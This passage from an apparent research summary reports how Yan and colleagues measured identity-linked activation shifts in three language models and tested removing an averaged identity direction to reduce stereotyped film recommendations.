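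The fit fell to 0.095 when shifts from one conversation were used to fit another conversation about the same identities. If most of the shift were a general representation of "Black user" or "woman", shifts from different conversations should have been largely interchangeable. Most of the shift was apparently specific to the hints, such as the holiday or hobby the user mentioned.

The small part of the shifts that conversations had in common could still affect the output. Yan and colleagues averaged the shifts for each identity into one direction and removed it from Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B. For Qwen3-8B users with hints of both race and age, this lowered the share of racially stereotyped films by 12.8 percentage points, while editing a random direction changed it by 0.1. These figures come from the highest strength tested, which goes beyond removal by reversing the component along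 the direction and making it four times as large. The edit was also hard to confine to one identity. It significantly reduced the targeted stereotypes in seven of 18 tests across the three models, and only three of those seven left the other identity's stereotypes unchanged.

The triplets would also let researchers compare the internal shifts that stated and implied identities produce, but Yan and colleagues used the stated-identity conversations only to calibrate the change in recommendations.
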